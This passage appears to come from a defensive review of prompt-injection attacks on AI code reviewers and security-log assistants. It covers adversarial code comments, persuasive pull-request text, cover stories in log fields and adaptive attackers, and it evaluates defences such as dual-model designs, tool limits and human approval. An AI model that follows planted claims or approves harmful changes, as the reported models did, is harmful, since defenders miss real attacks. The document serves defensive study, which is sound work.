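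Even a perfect detector of instructions would miss false claims that contain no instructions. With a sample of only 32 texts, a filter that caught none of them could still have a true detection rate of up to about 11%, though a rate that low would be of little use to a defender. Shah reported the gap to Google, which replied that its reward programme does not cover bypasses of its safety guardrails.

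### Removing comments from code

An operator can delete comments before a review without changing what the program does. Cloudflare recommends this and calls it "trivial but highly effective", but reports no test of it.

Thornton did test it, and advises against it because it lowered detection for the weaker models:

| Model | Flaws caught with adversarial comments | Flaws caught after removing comments |
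|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.9% | 95.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 93.0% | 89.0% |

The main evidence against removing comments is a drop of four percentage points in DeepSeek Chat's detection rate. The rate was 89.0% on programs that never had comments, 93.0% with adversarial comments, and 89.0% again after those comments were removed. The initial gain was small enough to be due to chance. The comments had done little harm in Thornton's experiment, so removing them could do little to improve detection.

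The two columns are also hard to compare. Each model reviewed 100 programs with the adversarial comments left in, but about 290 versions with comments removed. The larger set apparently included the 30 easier programs several times, which would make removing comments look more effective than it was.

A better measure of what is lost by removing comments is how much honest ones help. DeepSeek Chat caught 92% of flaws in programs with accurate comments and 89% in programs with none. For the other four commercial models, the difference was about one percentage point or less. Even these small differences may overstate the benefit, because Thornton's accurate comments included explicit warnings about the flaw, and a programmer who knew about a flaw would normally fix it. But his programs were short, and comments may help more in a large project, where a comment may be the only explanation of how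 a function depends on code in another file.

Thornton also ran the review twice, once with comments and once without, and kept the findings from both runs. The four models caught between 94.5% and 97.2% of the flaws this way. The approach is a sensible compromise because a reassuring comment can't suppress findings in the run that leaves comments out. But it costs twice as much and keeps the false alarms from both runs, which Thornton couldn't count because the tests included no sound code.

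The adaptive attack in *ALIBI* is a harder test, because its comments really did mislead the detectors. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tried three defences while the attacker kept revising the comments. The table shows the share of previously caught flaws that the attacker managed to hide:

| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Instruction to distrust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
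| Instruction to judge the code first, then read the comments | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100.0% |
| Separate analysis of the code without comments | 49.6% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |

The instructions barely helped three of the four detectors. The models often repeated the warning about untrusted comments but still relied on the false claim. For example, OpenVul and VulTrial later restated the claim as fact.

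For the separate analysis, the detector first examined a copy of the code without comments, then received that analysis along with the full code. This stopped every attack on VulnLLM-R but almost none on VulTrial, where copies of the model reopened the question when they debated it. Analyzing the code without attacker text protects the verdict only if that text can't overturn it in a later step.

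In a fourth defence, another model read each comment and deleted any claim that couldn't be verified from the visible code. Between 0.4% and 2.8% of the attack comments got past this filter, depending on the detector. That looks like the best result, but Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested the filter only on finished attack comments and did not let the attacker revise them to get past it. The result also doesn't measure how many honest comments the filter would delete. It might delete true statements about code in another file, because they are just as hard to verify from one function as false ones.

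### Hiding what the author wrote about a change

In a pull request, the operator can hide the description, the commit message and the comments from the review agent and leave only the code. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this on the harmful changes that had got past Claude Code and CodeRabbit. The table shows how many changes each tool failed to reject:

| What the tool received | Claude Code (17 changes) | CodeRabbit (16 changes) |
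|---|---|---|
| A description that only named the changed files | 1 | 3 |
| The adaptive attacker's text | 17 | 15 |
| The same, without the description | 5 | 11 |
| The same, without the description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| The same, without the description and comments | 1 | 4 |
| The code alone | 1 | 3 |

When both tools read only the code, they rejected every change they had rejected before the attacker wrote anything persuasive. They still approved the changes that had needed no persuasion, and three of those approvals came from the fault in CodeRabbit's software.

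Hiding the description worked for most of Claude Code's reviews but few of CodeRabbit's. In one case, CodeRabbit searched the code for a function that makes text safe to display, found its name in a comment where the attacker had put it, and approved a change that never called the function. Either a commit message or a comment could be enough to hide a flaw from CodeRabbit, so if an operator removes only one of them, an attacker can still use the other.

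These results are encouraging, but the attacker wrote the text for reviewers that could read it. An attacker who knew that the project hid all descriptions and comments would put the false claims elsewhere, such as in function names or tests. The operator can't delete those without changing the code under review.

Hiding the description also keeps the agent from reading the author's reasons, so it will probably object to some sound changes. The experiment did not measure this because every change in it was harmful. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that projects could stop running automated security reviews on strangers' pull requests, since a false approval may be worse than no review.

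### Training models to rank instructions by source

The companies that make models can reduce the problem for every operator by training models to rank the sources of text. Software marks each part of a conversation with its source, such as the operator's instructions, the user's request or a tool result, before sending it to the model. In training, the company gives the model conflicting instructions and rewards it for following the higher-ranked source. Tool results rank lowest, so the model should not follow an order in a web page or log fetched by a tool.

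OpenAI published results for this kind of training on GPT-5 Mini, a small and now old model. Its score on conflicts between the operator's system instructions and the user rose from 0.84 to 0.95, and its score on difficult science questions did not change. It did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against the older model o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

The ranking helps only if the software labels the text correctly. In the simplest set-up that Pandey and Bhujang tested, the software pasted log entries into the user's message. A model that follows the ranking would then give an attacker's words the same rank as the analyst's. An operator can avoid this by passing logs to the model as tool results.

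Newer models have done well in the companies' own tests, although attacks through data still succeed far more often than attacks by the user:

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Orders from the user | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Orders in data | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Orders from the user | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Orders in data | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | 2.09% |
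| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | 0.41% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and those for GPT-6 Sol come from Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). The Claude figures come from Digital Applied (2026), which took them from Anthropic's system card, a company's published report on a model's safety tests. None of these figures cover the newest models, such as GPT-6.2, whose system card came out in November (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

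A rate of 2.87%, or about one attack in 35, is low for an assistant that opens a few web pages a day, but a security assistant may read thousands of entries written by people who want to mislead it. The rates vary with the task. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. None of the figures in the table measures how well the model labels log entries or reviews pull requests.

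Ranking instructions doesn't help a model decide which facts to believe. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 resisted instructions embedded in data better than earlier models did, but its relative weakness was accepting claims of authorisation that it could not verify. That finding probably concerns claims by users more than text in logs, but a note forged to look like it came from a SOC administrator exploits the same weakness.

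### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A test with fixed attack texts can make a defence look much stronger than it is. In *ALIBI*, the instruction to judge the code first cut the attacker's success rate against OpenVul by more than a third on the first set of comments, from 81.7% to 51.3%. But after five rounds of revision, the attacker had hidden 91.3% of the flaws, nearly as many as without the defence.

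Shah cites 2025 work by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested. Canale's cover stories also got past an instruction telling the model to distrust every field.

The tests of scrubbing, guardrail classifiers, the comment filter and hidden descriptions all used texts that nobody had revised to beat those defences. Their results are best read as upper limits on protection against a determined attacker. The guardrail result is especially discouraging because the classifiers failed before anyone had tried to evade them.

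Repeated attempts help an attacker even against a well-trained model. Against Claude Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, the success rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With extra safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th. If every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded long before the 200th attempt. Some situations must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, which an average rate doesn't show.

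Attackers who revise their attempts using the tools' feedback succeed more often than luck with repeated attempts would explain. When Alexopoulos and colleagues resubmitted the same harmful changes with bare descriptions, Claude Code approved them in 7 of 160 reviews and CodeRabbit in 11 of 130. They then took 17 changes that had got through only after revision based on the tools' feedback, and wrote ten new descriptions for each without using that feedback. At least one new description worked for 7 of the 17 changes.

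OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI uses to attack other models and find their weaknesses before release. The company trained it partly because its latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests. About 0.05% of the attacking model's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. If GPT-5.6 Sol was also trained against this attacker, someone using a different method might succeed more often.

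Defences that keep attacker text away from the decision seem to work better against attackers who adapt than defences that instruct the model to distrust the text. Analysing the code separately with its comments removed withstood every revised comment for VulnLLM-R, whereas the two instructions failed. The attacker can still try to place text somewhere else that the model reads.

An operator could also keep the agent's explanations private, so that attackers have less to learn from. This would hinder honest contributors, who need to know why the agent rejected their work. It would also do little to protect a project whose review settings are public. The attacker in Alexopoulos and colleagues' paper ran a private copy of the whole review process for less than $2 per attempt, and submitted to the real project only the version that had already passed.

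## Limiting what the assistant can do and checking what it reports

Filters and warnings let some attacks through, so an operator should plan for the ones that fool the model. The operator can limit what a misled assistant can do and check its reports against evidence the attacker did not write.

### Fewer tools and fewer keys

The simplest limit is to give an agent only tools that read. Shah's LogJack experiment showed agents running commands planted in log text. He points out that an agent with read-only tools can't give an attacker new permissions or run the attacker's program. He did not test this as a defence, but it follows because an agent can't use a command that the software doesn't offer.

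Some tools can do more than their names suggest. For example, `find`, a standard command for searching files, can also run another program on each file it finds. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) advise operators to replace it with a tool that only searches.

The GitHub demonstrations showed that read-only access does not protect secrets if the agent can also publish what it reads. Microsoft tells operators to follow the "Agents Rule of Two", which forbids giving one agent all three of outsiders' text, secrets and the ability to change or send things. The library could let one job read strangers' pull requests and post comments, and give the key for publishing software to a separate job that never reads those requests. The reviewing job still needs a key to use its model. Microsoft advises a separate key for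 each job, with as few permissions as possible, and an alert if somebody uses it from a new address. A thief who stole the reviewing job's key could run up a bill but couldn't release software in the library's name.

### Checking each command before it runs

An agent that repairs faults or blocks attackers needs tools that make changes, so conventional software has to check what it proposes. Shah suggests sorting commands by risk. The software would run commands that only read, ask a person before running those that change something, and refuse those that alter permissions or open a general command line. Such rules work even if nobody has noticed the planted text. But they depend on recognising dangerous commands, and Shah calls his list of patterns for doing so brittle.

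A stricter design doesn't let the model write commands. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model picks from six kinds of action, such as blocking a network address or disabling a user account, and names a target. Conventional software checks the target's format, inserts it into a prepared command and scans the result for forbidden programs and characters. An attacker who controls the model's answer can't attach a second command to an address, because the target would then fail the format check.

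The attacker can still influence which action and target the model chooses. In an exercise with three attack sequences, the model sometimes named an imprecise target or drifted to a different action. Koutidis and colleagues report that the checks stopped these errors before any command ran. A format check would still accept the address of the branch library across town, so the operator also needs a list of computers that the agent may never block.

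### Asking a person

A person can judge cases that fixed rules can't, but only if the approval request shows what they are approving. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for security operations centers, the system holds the riskiest commands until an analyst presses a button, and it keeps a permanent record of the evidence the agent cited. The system in *Trident* (2026) shows the exact command and labels any text in it that came from outsiders. Each approval covers that command once, so permission to block one address doesn't extend to the next.

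Approval works badly if requests come too often. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, and that people stop reading requests that annoy them. A misled agent may also get the same result without needing approval. If it has to ask before downloading a package, it could instead add code that uses the package and leave the programmer to download it when the program fails to build.

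### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Rules and approvals take effect after attacker text has already influenced the agent's decision. Another approach keeps the text away from the model that decides. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs:

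| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the details of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Get a wrong answer for the attacker's own document |
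| Dual model | A planning model uses tools, and a reading model without tools handles outside text | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a short program, and conventional software runs it | Falsify values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence any choice the model made before the removal |

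With map-reduce, the model would read each log entry separately, which would prevent a planted entry from changing what the assistant reports about the others. But conventional software would then have to detect patterns across entries, such as fifty failed logins from the same address.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model design in 2023. The planning model receives the operator's request and selects the tools. If the task involves outside text, the software gives that text to the reading model and stores the output under a label such as "summary 1". The planning model can then have the software show "summary 1" to the user or pass it to a tool, but it never receives the summary itself.

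This fixes which actions run, but an attacker can still change their details. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that hostile text can shape the reading model's answers, which the plan then uses. If the plan is to block whatever address the reading model finds in the log, the attacker can try to make the model return the wrong one.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, deals with this by recording where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The planning model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. CaMeL's software then runs the program and attaches to every value a record of its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against a rule and allows or refuses the call. For example, a rule can block a password change unless the new password came from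 the user.

CaMeL's records can miss an attacker's influence. Suppose a program marks an address as safe and changes the mark only if the log contains a certain phrase. If the phrase is missing, the change never runs, so CaMeL still treats the mark as trusted even though the attacker's text determined its value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identified this problem, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, inherits it.

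### When the evidence has to decide the next step

Fixed plans suit routine tasks better than investigations, where the planning model can't list every step in advance because one log entry may point to a computer and that computer's records to a program. *Trident* lets the planning model revise its plan using limited answers from the reading model, such as yes or no. The software counts how much information the answers could carry, with one bit for a yes-or-no answer and two for a choice among four.

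This limits the attacker's influence. If the answers can carry at most β bits in total, and other signals such as refused commands can carry at most σ bits, the attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of events. With a total of five bits, the limit is 32. The bound holds for a fixed request and fixed random choices by the models, and *Trident* includes a computer-checked proof of it.

Separation makes agents less useful. On a benchmark of 45 tasks, most of which required reading untrusted text to decide what to do, the system completed 54% to 74% under attack, depending on which of four models it used. On average, it completed more than the other defences in the comparison, and no tested attack succeeded when a person handled approvals. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 everyday tasks with no attack under way.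 Its rules blocked at least 17 tasks, and another 22 failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these planning mistakes.

### One alert, step by step

Return to the attacker who spends a night trying stolen passwords on library members' accounts, and suppose that a conventional rule raises an alert. The attacker's browser name contains a false claim that the traffic is the library's scheduled security test. In the morning an analyst asks the assistant to block the source if this was an attack, and otherwise to close the alert. A design like CaMeL could handle the request as follows:

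| Step | Part of the system | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning model | Writes the plan from the analyst's request, without seeing the log |
| 2 | Conventional software | Fetches the log entries and gives them to the reading model |
| 3 | Reading model | Answers "attack", "harmless" or "unclear" |
| 4 | Conventional software | Takes the source address from the field that the web server filled in |
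| 5 | Conventional software | Opens a ticket and asks for approval if the answer is "attack", closes the alert if it is "harmless", and passes it to the analyst if it is "unclear" |
| 6 | Rule on the blocking tool | Allows the block only with approval, and only if the address came from the server's field and isn't one of the library's own |

If the browser name had contained an instruction to block the branch library, the attack would have failed. The reading model has no tools and can return only one of three answers, and the address to block comes from a field that the attacker can't write.

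The false claim can still lead the reading model to answer "harmless", in which case the software closes the alert and nobody investigates. This breaks no rules, because the analyst asked the assistant to close harmless alerts. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this branch steering, meaning that the attacker can't add a step to the plan but can influence which of its branches runs. Counting bits doesn't help either, because the attacker needs only one wrong answer.

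Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before it runs. In a simulated SOC, their checker rejected all seven deliberately unsafe plans, including one that isolated a computer without approval and one that never isolated it. A simplified version of CaMeL caught only one, as they expected, because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. But a rule that every plan must isolate a computer would be no use for triage, where many alerts are false alarms.

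The library could stop the assistant from closing alerts and let it only recommend what to do. But an analyst who trusts a mistaken recommendation to close an alert would still miss the attack, so someone or something has to check the report itself.

### Adding findings from static analysis

In code review, static analysis can provide a second opinion. Thornton ran conventional checking programs on his test code, added their findings to the prompt, and asked four models to verify each finding:

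| Model | Flaws caught with adversarial comments | With static-analysis findings added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.9% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 92.0% | 96.6% |

The average rose from about 93% to 96.9%, the best result of the four defences Thornton tried. Unlike reviewing the code twice, this method needs only one call to the model.

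Real projects would probably gain less. Thornton had confirmed that static analysis could detect every flaw in his collection, so a team that ignored the models and acted on the static analysis findings might have caught them all. The models still missed about 3% when given those findings. As in his test of removing comments, the runs with the defence also seem to have included the easier programs several times, which would explain part of the gain. All his programs contained a flaw, so he couldn't test whether the findings also caused more false alarms.

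### When the second opinion is wrong

Static-analysis notes can also be false. In Liu and Gao's 16,572 audits, false assurances lowered detection by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did little harm and sometimes helped. For example, DeepSeek Chat correctly cleared 67% of repaired functions when the notes were true and 79% when the notes wrongly listed a check as missing. Showing the model all the true notes raised its accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

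A team should therefore be more suspicious of a tool's assurances than of its alarms. Telling the model to be suspicious, however, did not work reliably. When Liu and Gao presented each assurance as a claim to verify, DeepSeek Chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. On a new set of functions, it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note didn't help either.

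Checking the claims in a separate call worked better. The model first received the code and the tool's claims, and had to say whether the code confirmed each claim, contradicted it or left it unsettled. A second call then audited the code, with a list of the claims that the code had contradicted. Liu and Gao fixed this method in advance and tried it on 141 new vulnerable functions with false assurances:

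| Model | Detected without the separate check | Detected with it | Gained | Lost | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 54% | 66% | 23 | 6 | 0.002 |
| Qwen Plus | 78% | 84% | 15 | 7 | 0.13 |

DeepSeek Chat gained 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 5 to 19) and did no worse when the notes were true. Qwen Plus gained 6 points, which was not statistically significant. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026.

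Detection also depends on what the second call receives. In an earlier comparison, listing the contradicted claims raised DeepSeek Chat's detection by 13 points, while silently removing them raised it by 6.

Reading the function alone was enough to refute every false assurance in this study. An attacker would be more likely to succeed by citing a protection in another file, as the comments in *ALIBI* did. In that case, the separate check should report that it could not verify or refute the claim, and the surrounding software should send the case for further investigation.

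### Citing the log and testing the flaw

For logs, Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the specific fields behind any judgement that an entry is benign. They would also forbid it from recommending inaction unless software can check the supporting evidence. They did not test either rule, but both are easy to apply to the library's alert. The software would confirm that the quoted value appears in the cited field, then look up who wrote it. If the "harmless" verdict rests only on the browser name, the alert goes to an analyst, because the visitor wrote that value.

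This check would have caught the false addresses in Neaves's demonstrations, because they did not match the addresses the servers had recorded. It would not catch an attack that the summary leaves out, because there would be no citation to check. The software therefore also has to compare the summary with the full list of alerts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar problem with an assistant that recommends products. Its citations may support what it says about the product it recommends but not show that a planted review unfairly ruled out a competitor.

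A test that triggers a reported flaw in code gives the report stronger support. If the review agent thinks the library's search page allows SQL injection, it can write a test that tries this on a copy of the site. If the test works, a maintainer can repeat it without relying on the agent's explanation, and run it again after the repair. Requiring a test would also have exposed the six rejections in Chen and colleagues' comparison where CodeRabbit blocked a harmful change but did not correctly explain the flaw. The test has to run on an isolated machine without secrets, because it runs code that an outsider wrote.

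A test that fails to trigger the flaw proves much less, since the agent may have written it badly or the flaw may depend on rare timing. If maintainers dismissed every finding without a working test, an attacker could evade review by choosing flaws that are hard to demonstrate. Tests help maintainers decide what to fix first, but they can't show that the code is safe.

### Rules that the model cannot overrule

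A conventional rule that raises an alert after fifty failed logins in a minute doesn't interpret English, so a cover story in the browser name can't affect it. The library loses this protection if the model can close the rule's alerts. Pandey and Bhujang recommend treating the model's output on severe alerts as advice only. The model could still summarise such an alert or raise its priority, but only a person could close it.

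Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model misses 20% of 1,000 attacks and a separate rule misses 10%. If either one can send an attack to an analyst, the library misses only the attacks that both miss. If the model can overrule the rule, the library also misses any attack that only one of them catches.

| How the failures overlap | Either can raise an alert | The model can overrule the rule |
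|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% (20 attacks) | 1 − (0.80 × 0.90) = 28% (280 attacks) |
| The model also misses everything the rule misses | 10% (100 attacks) | 20% (200 attacks) |

Failures are independent if the rule does no worse on the attacks that the model misses than on the others. An attacker will try to make both fail at once, for example by guessing passwords slowly enough to stay under the rule's limit while using a cover story to mislead the model. Both may also miss a login that succeeds on the first attempt with a stolen password. So the 2% is probably too optimistic. The library can measure the overlap by running the model and the rule on the same known attacks and counting those that both miss.

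Koutidis and colleagues found a similar effect when they combined filters for planted text. Their full filter used an unnamed model with 14 billion parameters and caught 94.5% of 200 planted texts, but it raised the typical time per entry from 0.3 to 14 seconds. To save time, they had a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, screen each entry first and pass on only the suspicious ones. Detection fell to 58.0%, because the small model could clear an entry by itself. When they instead added a pattern-matching program that could block entries but never clear them, detection rose slightly, to 95.0%. The planted texts came from general collections of harmful requests, so these figures don't measure how well the filters would catch a cover story.

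Keeping alerts open uses up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save. A team could let the model close minor alerts and have a person check a random sample of those it closes. This would be a poor way to save time on severe alerts, since in Canale's test even Gemini 4 closed every alert on some attacks when nobody had planted any text.

### People who trust the report too much

In most of these designs, a person makes the final decision, often after reading the model's report. An analyst who reads only the report cannot check the model's work independently, because they see only the evidence the model selected. Excessive reliance on automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias, leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the system did not flag, which is what an attacker who suppresses an alert wants.

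Liu and Gao summarise the research on how people rely on automated advice. In a review of software that advises doctors, Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice led users to make mistakes, and that the risk depended partly on how the software presented the advice and how much effort it took to check. Explanations do not always help. One study found that they made people rely on the advice more, while another found that they reduced over-reliance when checking the advice was easier than doing the task alone. A link from each of the assistant's statements to the original log entry is therefore likely to help an analyst more than a long account of the model's reasoning.

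People also rely less on bad advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing the advice. A SOC could have analysts judge some alerts before showing them the model's verdict. This would take longer, but the disagreements would reveal mistakes by both the model and the analysts.

People may not realise that an assistant has misled them. Thornton cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that experts also make the opposite mistake, often ignoring good advice from software. None of this research tested SOC analysts with reports that an attacker had manipulated, so we can't infer from it how often they would notice.
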